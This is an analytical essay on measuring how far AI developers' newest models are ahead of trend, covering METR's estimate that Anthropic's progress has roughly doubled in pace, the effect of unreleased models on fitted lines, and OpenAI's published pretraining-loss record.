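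*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* forecast a 50% time horizon of 40.3 hours and an 80% time horizon of 5.5 hours. The forecast seemed well supported, because the paper's line explained more than 99% of the variation in the 50% horizon among earlier Claude models. For Opus 4.7, the paper predicted 18.8 hours at 50% and 2.6 hours at 80%.

A line that fits past models this well can still be wrong about a stronger one, and other forecasts of the 50% horizon were very different. On the day of the announcement, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted only 16 hours. That forecast also used combined capability scores, and its fit to 14 reasoning models explained nearly 98% of the variation.

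*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* predicted 87 hours by a different method. It assumed a previous horizon doubling time of three months and divided that by the slope ratio of 4.28 to get 0.7 months. At that rate, the horizon would double 2.86 times in the two months since Opus 4.6, going from 12 hours to 87. The forecast therefore depends on the fragile late breakpoint. At a more usual 105 days per doubling, going from 12 hours to 16, 40 or 87 hours represents about 1.5, 6 or 10 months of progress, respectively.

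METR's result for the 50% horizon was too imprecise to distinguish between the two lower forecasts. Its 95% interval for an early version, 8.5 to 55 hours, includes both 16 and 40 hours but not 87. The 80% horizon, the better test, was 3 hours 6 minutes, 44% shorter than predicted.

*Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a follow-up to the original forecast, said this result had led some readers to think the jump was smaller than expected. It argued that the comparison was not a fair test because METR had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while the AECI score was for the April version. AISI had found a substantial gap between the two versions on cyber tasks, so a similar gap in software engineering is plausible.

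The follow-up also refitted the line to the new AECI values in the Opus 4.8 card:

| Model | Predicted 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.0 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 33.8 hours | 4.6 hours |

The revision lowered Mythos Preview's predicted 50% horizon from 40.3 hours to 33.8, a difference of almost a month of progress at 105 days per doubling, although the model itself had not changed. When the follow-up appeared, METR had published no result for the April version, and in May it listed Opus 4.7 among the models it had no time horizon for. So the forecasts for those versions had not yet been confirmed or refuted.

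METR's result is still useful for dating the model. The 6.5-month lead was calculated from the April version's score and the date in February when staff first had an early version. If the fitted relationship holds, METR's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes corresponds to an AECI score of about 156, roughly two points below the April version's. Using that score with the February date gives a lead of about four and a half months.

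METR tested its version in March, so it may have been better than the one staff received in February. But a calculation that does not use the AECI gives a similar answer. A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gave Opus 4.6's 80% horizon as 1 hour 10 minutes. The early version's horizon was 1.4 doublings longer, or about five months of progress at 105 days per doubling. Staff received the early version less than three weeks after the release of Opus 4.6, so it would have been a little over four months ahead of a line through that model.

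## What unreleased models do to the line

Anthropic left Mythos Preview out of the fitted trend line when it estimated how far above trend the model was. METR, in its assessment of 5 November 2026, included several of Anthropic's unreleased models in the fit. The recent part of METR's line is about twice as steep as the earlier part, so a score gap that used to correspond to six months now corresponds to about three.

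### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR to examine its data while the company was preparing to go public. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work. Its researchers were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and together worked about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the researchers held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, use of AI and the computing power used for training. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR took those models'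 scores from Anthropic's data.

METR used the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and put a breakpoint in October 2025. It found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then as they did between March 2024 and the breakpoint, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, Anthropic makes as much progress in 12 months as it would have made in almost 23 months at the earlier pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's chart in several ways, gives the recent slope as 29 points a year, so the earlier slope must have been about 15.

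METR also estimated the ratio in other ways and got values from 1.1, which is hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. It got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The table applies these ratios to a model 6 points above the line, assuming an earlier slope of 15.3 points a year and the same gap in every row.

| Slope ratio | Slope (points a year) | Lead for a 6-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no speed-up) | 15.3 | 4.7 months |
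| 1.1 (lowest of METR's estimates) | 16.8 | 4.3 months |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 21.4 | 3.4 months |
| 1.5 (bottom of the 95% interval) | 22.9 | 3.1 months |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 29.0 | 2.5 months |
| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | 42.7 | 1.7 months |

METR gave two possible reasons why the ratio is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the other developers' scores less reliable than Anthropic's.

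Anthropic was also catching up with the industry, which probably explains part of the difference. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.7 months behind the industry's trend line, and a year later Anthropic held the record. An industry moving at 1.4 times its old pace makes 16.8 months of progress in a year. A company that also closes a 3.7-month gap makes 20.5 months of progress, or 1.7 times the old pace. This calculation is rough because the 3.7 months come from the public ECI and the ratios from the AECI.

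#### What readers cannot check

METR's overall conclusion draws on more than the chart. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR called this estimate very uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

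The public version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it as information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can argue about the AECI line, but they can't check the evidence METR considered stronger. Publishing that evidence might not settle the argument, because METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about them.

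Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR's expectations also seem unlikely to have biased it toward finding a substantial speed-up, since Mowshowitz says its team had not expected one.

### The threshold of two

The slope ratio matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

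- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

METR's ratio of 1.9 is just below the first condition's threshold of two, but its interval extends well above and below that. METR also compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic had a sustained period of faster progress during those months, the ratio under the policy would be lower than 1.9. METR listed an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

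On the second condition, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The current pace is 1.9 times the old one, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also derives 1.7 from METR's figures, and describes this as five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a published scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. That baseline is a forecast rather than a trend line, so the five months can't be compared with a model's lead over past models.

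Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" it. In its public risk report in August, the company had acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since neither estimate is precise enough to show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

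### How one unreleased model shortens the next one's lead

Suppose a developer's trend line is at 150 points when its slope changes. Over the next year, the developer releases three models, one every four months, which score 158, 166 and 174. The line through them rises 24 points a year. Two months after the third release, the developer finishes an unreleased model that scores 184. The line has reached 178 by then, so the model is 6 points above it, or three months ahead.

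The developer then reveals that on the day of its third release, it already had another private model, which scored 178. An analyst adds this older model and refits the line from the breakpoint. The slope rises to 25.6 points a year, and the line reaches 179.8 on the newest model's date. The newest model is now 4.2 points above the line, a lead of just under two months. The estimated lead has shrunk by a third, although the model itself hasn't changed.

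The lead shrinks mostly because the line is higher. If the gap had stayed at 6 points, the steeper slope alone would have reduced the lead only from 3 months to 2.8. If the analyst kept adding private models this way, the line would eventually run through the middle of them, and the average private model would no longer be ahead of trend.

The change at the breakpoint has a much larger effect. If Anthropic's trend had continued at about 15 points a year after October 2025, it would have been nearly 14 points below METR's steeper line a year later. A model on METR's line would then be 11 months ahead of the old trend, so an analyst who reports a lead has to say which line it is measured from.

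#### Two small gaps

Not all of the unreleased models on METR's chart are far above the public ones. Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date on the chart as a public model. dprkay takes this to mean that each pair is two checkpoints of the same pretrained model.

The unreleased model in each pair scores 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public one. That is a lead of about three weeks at 29 points a year, and would be about six weeks at half that rate.

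With leads this short, the choice of date can matter more than the slope. At a slope of 29 points a year, dating either model three weeks earlier would double its lead. Model 2 has no release date of its own, so its position on the chart depends on which public model METR matched it with.

### The line with and without them

Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace. He says one can argue for that view if one looks only at public models. He also says that including the newest unreleased models raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7, in an Anthropic system card for one of its Haiku models, to METR's 1.9.

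That increase changes a model's estimated lead only slightly. With an earlier slope of 15.3 points a year, a ratio of 1.7 gives a slope of 26, so a model 6 points above the line is 2.8 months ahead instead of 2.5. Some of the increase may also come from other differences between Anthropic's analysis and METR's, so the effect of the unreleased models could be smaller still.

The unreleased models provide more evidence about the shape of the line. Just after Mythos Preview appeared, a one-time jump and a steeper slope could fit its score equally well, because they give different predictions only for later models. If both lines start from the same score and one rises 29 points a year while the other rises 15, they are about 7 points apart after six months. Anthropic's later private models provide extra scores in that period.

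*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread with a new post about METR's assessment, says the change is visible even without the private models, since Anthropic's slope on the ordinary ECI also roughly doubled in late 2025. The post describes the data as sparse and noisy, so there may be too few public scores to distinguish a jump from a change of slope.

Adding private models can also bias the slope. The ones dprkay names, from the early version of Mythos Preview to Model 4, are all at the recent end of the chart. If the older models are plotted by release date and the newest ones by earlier, internal dates, the recent slope will be too steep. For example, suppose the last model on the chart would have come out two months later if Anthropic had released it in the usual way. The 29-point rise would then have taken 14 months instead of 12, which lowers the slope to 25 points a year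 and the ratio to about 1.6. Giving Model 2 and the early Model 3 the same dates as public models should avoid this problem for those two, but the problem could still affect Model 4.

Leaving private models out creates the opposite problem, because a developer that starts keeping its best models private will appear to slow down. Private models should be included in the fit when applying the threshold in Anthropic's policy, which concerns the company's actual pace. A line fitted only to released models is the better baseline for judging how far a private model is beyond what the public can use.

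### Why the line may have become steeper

#### AI is speeding up the research

METR thinks most of the current acceleration comes from AI helping Anthropic's researchers, although it says other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. But researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

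Cotra estimates how much help from AI this explanation requires. Progress depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so speeding up their work does not speed up discoveries by the same amount. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, and researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.

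Cotra raises this to about ten times for today, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The closeness of the two figures is fairly weak support, since each step in the calculation is rough and Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too optimistic.

If ideas keep getting harder to find, the line will keep its new, steeper slope only as long as the help from AI keeps growing.

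#### Mythos was a larger kind of model

Todd suggested in the spring that Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute for Mythos. Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times larger. An increase like that makes future capabilities arrive sooner, but a company can't keep making increases that large at the same pace.

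dprkay tested a version of this idea by having Claude Opus 5.5 refit METR's chart. A jump at Mythos alone does not fit the later models. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. This is the same kind of fit as Epoch AI's split between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

If Anthropic's use of Mythos caused the steeper slope, the slope should have steepened some time after that use began, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model well and the models they train with its help take time to finish. dprkay tried starting the steeper slope ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, and got a ratio of 1.69. Both of dprkay's ratios are within METR's 95% interval, so the refits differ from METR's fit less in the recent slope than in whether there was also a jump.

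METR said that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, which seems to be evidence against a jump from a larger model. But dprkay thinks METR may have meant only the change in slope. Mythos Preview is hard to explain without some kind of jump, since Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and scored more than 4 points lower.

The two model families have also improved at different rates. In dprkay's refits, the Opus models alone rise 34.8 points a year and the Mythos models 27 to 29. If both continued, Opus would soon overtake the larger Mythos models, so at least one slope will probably change. Anthropic may have improved Opus quickly by training it on the output of Mythos, a method called distillation. But Opus 5.5 and Model 3 are already close to the Mythos line, so dprkay considers this only a partial explanation. dprkay also warns that the error bars are very large and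 that the whole pattern could be noise.

#### Anthropic got OpenAI's speed-up a year later

The industry's trend line became about twice as steep in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. nostalgebraist argues that this reflected a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models set the industry's records for a while. Anthropic's line showed no change in 2024 but steepened similarly in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once because of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning.

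The argument accounts for the similar break at OpenAI, which is awkward for METR's explanation. Even if coding agents caused Anthropic's break, they can't have caused OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. The argument is also compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. As dprkay noticed, one Anthropic researcher quoted in METR's report favoured a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

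METR's evidence that AI is now the main cause counts against nostalgebraist's explanation, though readers can't examine that evidence. Recent public scores also count against it. If nostalgebraist is right, the industry's line should hardly change when Anthropic takes over the frontier from OpenAI, because both companies have already had their one speed-up. Yet the ECI record rose about twice as fast as before between June and November 2026, and Anthropic held the record at the start and end of that period. If Epoch AI's new scoring method does not account for most of that rise, the frontier has sped up a second time.

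### What to expect from the next unreleased model

Suppose Anthropic's next unreleased model scores 6 points above its current trend line.

If METR is right and the acceleration continues at its present rate, the model is about two and a half months ahead. If AI's contribution to research keeps growing faster than ideas get harder to find, the line will bend upwards and reach the model's score sooner. If that contribution stalls, the line will flatten towards its old slope and could take nearly five months to rise the same 6 points.

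With dprkay's jump and milder slope, and assuming the same earlier slope of 15.3, the line rises about 25 points a year and the model is 2.9 months ahead. The model's size then matters too. If it is in the same class as Mythos, the line already includes the jump. If it is in a new, larger class, some of the 6 points may be another jump, and Anthropic's next model of the usual size could easily score lower, as Opus 4.7 did after Mythos Preview.

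dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached about twice the old one only recently. On that view, the single slope fitted since October 2025 is an average of a slower period and a faster one. The current slope could then be steeper than the fitted one, making the lead shorter than two and a half months.

If nostalgebraist is right, the model is also about two and a half months ahead of Anthropic's line, but there is less reason to expect that line to steepen again. An analyst could use the recent slope for the next few models without assuming that AI will keep speeding up the research.

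Future scores should help to distinguish these explanations, but slowly. If two lines start from the same score today and rise 29 and 25 points a year, they will be only 4 points apart after a year, and a model on the shallower line will be 1.7 months behind the steeper one. With error bars of around two points either way, like those on Epoch AI's public scores, one such model would not be enough to tell the two lines apart.

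## Pretraining loss as the measuring stick

Capability scores have error bars of two points either way, so they are too coarse to measure a lead of a few weeks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, tracks the company's progress since GPT-3.5 by pretraining loss instead of benchmarks. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, which has completed only the first long stage of training, predicts text it has not seen.

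### From probabilities to a loss

At each point in a text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 90%, 50%, 80% and 25%. The negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 0.60. The last token contributes more than half of the total. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e^0.60, or about 1.8, which means the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice between 1.8 equally likely tokens.

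Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is equivalent to training a predictor. Storing a token takes about −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a model with a lower loss can compress the same text into a smaller file.

A loss means even less to most people than an ECI score. If it falls by 0.02, the probability of the right token has risen by about 2% on average, for example from 50% to 51%. You can't tell from that number what the new model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (cited in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a 2026 post on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase). This makes it tempting to convert the loss into months.

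#### Scoring a model before it is finished

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan adds that developers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

A developer can therefore measure the loss on the day pretraining ends, or earlier on a checkpoint. The measurement doesn't require giving the model tools or checking runs for cheating. It also has no maximum score for strong models to cluster near. The loss does have a floor, because no model can predict every token in a text, but nobody has to write harder questions each time models improve.

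Outsiders can't do any of this for an unreleased model, because they would need the base model's probabilities. To extend OpenAI's record, they would also need the text OpenAI tested on.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI measured all its models on one fixed set of text that it had taken from its own codebase and held out of training. The chart also includes an unreleased internal model. Pachocki conceded that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

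According to Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, was an exception and had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came more than a year later. The main decline began with GPT-5.3. Loss dropped by a very large amount from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and the internal model's loss was lower still.

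Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one breakpoint to this record for METR, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the later pace, the line falls by nearly 0.12 in nine months, more than it fell from 2022 to the breakpoint.

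The ratio of seven is less certain than the decimal places make it look. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

### What the break does to a lead

On a loss chart, a model is ahead if it is below the trend line. The gap converts into months as before, with the yearly fall in loss as the slope.

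Here is the lead for a model whose loss is 0.02 below the line. The middle rows apply METR's range to the old slope of 0.022.

| Slope used | Fall in loss per year | Lead for a gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | 10.9 months |
| Four times as steep | 0.088 | 2.7 months |
| Ten times as steep | 0.220 | 1.1 months |
| METR's fit since February 2026 | 0.156 | 1.5 months |

The same small gap corresponds to almost a year on the old slope and about six or seven weeks on the new one. For the internal model, each 0.01 below the line corresponds to five and a half months on the old slope and a little over three weeks on the new one.

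The choice of line to measure the gap from matters even more. If the old line had continued after February 2026, it would have been 0.10 above the new one by mid-November. The old line falls by 0.022 a year, so it would take more than four and a half years to fall by 0.10. A model exactly on the new trend, and so no better than expected from OpenAI, would therefore be over four years ahead of the old one. Mythos Preview's lead on SWE-bench Verified was also so long because the trend line was nearly flat.

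#### The internal model's date

According to Raschka, OpenAI's chart plots models by release or evaluation date. The internal model has no release date, so its position must depend on when OpenAI evaluated it. But the line that Cotra and colleagues fitted uses the other models' release dates.

Suppose OpenAI evaluates a new base model in November and releases the finished product three months later, exactly on the trend line. The line falls by 0.039 in those three months, so on the November chart the model is 0.039 below the line and looks three months ahead, even though it will be on trend at release. This mismatch is easier to overlook on the new slope than on the old one because the line falls faster. It could explain some of the visible gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model.

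### Could the shape be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits its set of held-out text is small. A small sample is less of a problem here than in a poll, because every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises the loss of all of them. A bigger concern is that the sample represents only one kind of text, OpenAI's own code.

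A developer can also lower its loss on code by training on more code. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that still improve pretraining. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, its loss on its own code would fall faster than its loss on novels or legal documents, so part of the steeper slope would be specific to code.

The published figures also may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old system and an average loss of 0.60 per token, for a total of 600. If the new system splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well still has a total loss of 600, but its average is now 0.63. On the old slope, that 0.03 increase would hide well over a year of progress.

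An uncorrected change of this kind would make the trend before 2026 look flatter than it was, and so exaggerate the ratio of seven. It could not produce the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again at the same time, in the opposite direction. The objection therefore applies less to the recent slope than to the earlier one.

### Faster research, or two years of it at once

The break is surprising because scaling laws, the formulas that predict loss from the size of a training run, imply that each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before. If OpenAI had kept its methods the same and increased its computing power at a steady rate, the curve should have flattened.

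One explanation is that research got faster, with AI doing more of the work. METR reached that conclusion about Anthropic. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. That forecast is of a larger, later change, so it doesn't establish what happened in February 2026.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, came a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining and applied two years of ordinary human research in one go. It then had far more computing power available than its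 earlier runs had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession.

gw counts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so a few overlapping runs would fit. gw calls this the null hypothesis, without claiming it is definitely what happened, and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

If gw is right, neither slope measures the pace of OpenAI's research. The old one is too flat because OpenAI was accumulating improvements without using them, and the new one is too steep because it released them together. The average fall from early 2024 to November 2026 is about 0.06 a year. At that pace, a model 0.02 below the line is four months ahead, compared with eleven months on the old slope and six weeks on the new one.

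GPT-4.5 complicates this story a little. In early 2025, OpenAI could evidently train a base model with a much lower loss just by making it larger. But later that year, GPT-5.2's loss was back near GPT-4's. Perhaps large models were too expensive to serve to customers, or reinforcement learning gave better results for the same money. If so, the flat years were partly a choice. Either way, the effect on the chart is the same, because a company that returns to pretraining after a long break can make many easy gains.

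#### Anthropic's curve as a comparison

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This allows a partial test. If stored-up improvements were the whole explanation, a company with no such backlog should show no break in 2026.

Anthropic's pretraining loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, according to a METR update reported by Techkoll. METR thinks OpenAI's flat stretch accounts for part of the difference. This suggests a mix of causes. Something both companies share, such as help from AI or better chips, may have sped up pretraining in general, while OpenAI was also catching up after its flat stretch. The evidence for a shared cause is weak as long as Anthropic's change in trend is hard to see.

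METR also warns that the companies used different test data, so the two curves can't be compared directly. An analyst can't estimate a lead over Anthropic by placing OpenAI's internal model on Anthropic's line.

Raschka would like OpenAI's chart redrawn with computing power instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If all the models then fell on one smooth curve, the break would come from larger training runs. If the 2026 models had a lower loss than the old curve predicts for their computing power, OpenAI must have found better methods. The chart still would not show when OpenAI found them, and gw's account differs from the faster-research explanation on that timing.

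New models should settle this sooner than in Anthropic's case, because a backlog of improvements runs out. If the underlying pace is 0.06 a year and OpenAI has already used up its backlog, its loss six months from now will be about 0.05 higher than METR's line predicts. On the old slope, OpenAI took more than two years to lower its loss by that much.

### The same loss, 22 points apart

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and its reasoning model o3 in April 2025. Lorica points out that the two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss can't measure.

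Draw a loss trend line through GPT-4o. When o3 appeared eleven months later with the same loss, the line had moved on, so o3 was eleven months behind trend. Now draw a capability line through GPT-4o, rising at the ECI's 14 points a year. A gain of 22 points takes 19 months on that line, and only eleven had passed, so o3 was eight months ahead. The two measures disagree by more than a year and a half about the same model. (Epoch AI's earlier lists put o3 a few points lower, which would shorten its lead on the ECI by some months but not bring the two measures close to agreement.)

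Pretraining loss and the capability measures also disagree over the longer record. Progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in METR's time horizons that October, but OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. In early 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply, but METR finds no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index, the MCI.

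On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and how well they use extra output, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. Getting better at using extra output can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. The ECI and the MCI don't limit how much output models use, so both skills affect the scores. The balance between the two skills has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

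This fits GPT-4o and o3 well, but it is a weaker explanation of 2026. For the capability scores to show no break while the base models improved seven times as fast, gains from the other source would have had to slow at about the time the base models sped up, and by about enough to offset the speedup. That may have happened, since OpenAI could have moved people and computing power from that source to the base models. METR presents the idea only as a possible explanation, in a research note that had less review than its usual reports.

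An unreleased model's lead in loss therefore describes only its base model. If the base model is six weeks ahead in loss, the finished product could be further ahead or well behind, depending on how much reinforcement learning it gets.

### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published the record to propose common limits for AI companies, based on loss and other measurements, rather than to measure leads. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to a limit on computing power. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on the amount used would miss.

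Kaplan welcomed the proposal and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability, including on the ECI, with almost no change in loss. A company could stay under the limit and still build a much more capable model, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3.

According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, a limit would also give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

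That last concern closely resembles gw's account of OpenAI. If a company waited at the limit for a year, its published loss would stay flat while its researchers collected improvements it was not yet allowed to use. Once it could use them, its loss would drop steeply. An analyst who had fitted a line to the flat year would probably report that the next model was years ahead of trend.

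## Why months on a trend line are not months of development

A large lead in capability scores, like one in pretraining loss, need not mean that a developer's researchers have worked longer or faster than anyone else's. Some people take "seven months ahead" to mean that the developer has worked seven months longer than its rivals, while others think it did seven months' work in much less time. People who defend computer systems tend to take it as a forecast that everyone else will need seven months to reach the same level. A trend chart shows only scores and dates, so each of these conclusions needs an extra assumption.

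Suppose that on 1 June the trend line is at 150 points and rising one point a month, and a company announces a model that scores 157.

The model's seven-month lead on the trend line reflects seven extra months of work only if scores depend solely on how long a company has worked. The company may have started on the same day as its nearest rival, with equally good methods, and scored higher because it used five times as many chips.

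The seven months are a sign of fast development only if the company started on the new model when it finished the previous one. If the previous model came out on 1 April and scored 148, exactly on trend, the company has then gained nine points in two months, four and a half times the usual pace. But if a separate team had been working on the new model for two years, the team could have reached that score without working faster than usual.

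The forecast assumes that rivals are on the trend line and will keep improving at the same rate, which would bring them to 157 on 1 January. But a rival may already have an unreleased model with that score and release it next week. Or the score may depend on a data centre that takes two years to build, in which case no rival will match it by January. Only later releases can show how long rivals took.

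In all of these histories, the chart has the same dot seven points above the same line.

### What can lift a model above the line

More computing power is the simplest cause of a higher score. Researchers often treat it as interchangeable with better methods. For example, the takeoff model in *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* represents a model's capability by its effective training compute, which combines hardware performance with software efficiency. Software that makes each calculation five times as effective raises effective compute fivefold, and so does using five times as many chips with the old software. An analyst who sees only the score can't tell which happened.

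Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year. A company that makes one training run five times larger than usual gains about 0.7 years of progress (log 5 ÷ log 10), or more than eight months, without any new ideas. A developer gets the same kind of jump by adding a size class above its largest models.

A company that is catching up can also rise above its own trend line, because it knows from the leaders' products what is possible and can use any methods they have published.

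A company can also look faster than it is if it delayed announcing its earlier model. Suppose the company in the example had its 148-point model ready on 1 February but held it back until 1 April. The nine-point gain then took four months instead of two, so the company's real pace was half the pace calculated from the announcement dates. The delay doesn't change the new model's lead over the industry's line, because that lead depends only on the new model's own date and score.

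Developers can also train on tasks that resemble the ones in the index. Suppose an index weights ten benchmarks equally, and a developer trains on tasks like those in four of them. If its model gains ten points on those four and nothing on the rest, the combined score rises by about four points. On a trend line that rises one point a month, that puts the model about four months further ahead, though it has not improved at the kinds of work the other six benchmarks test.

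Todd adds that the steeper pace could last, because an AI model may pick up general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that carry over from tasks of several weeks to tasks of several months. Scores on long tasks would then rise faster without any extra research effort. A commenter doubted this because a junior programmer who becomes good at projects lasting weeks is still not as good as a senior one at running a project that lasts years.

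### What lifted Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. It was also roughly six months of trend progress beyond Claude Opus 4.6, which came two months earlier. If faster research were the whole explanation, research at Anthropic must have been running at about three times its usual speed.

AI assistance was probably too weak for that in early 2026. In February, the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos Preview, the average estimate was four times. Todd was sceptical of these figures because a METR study had found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Ryan Greenblatt thought the true figure for Mythos Preview was closer to 1.6 times.

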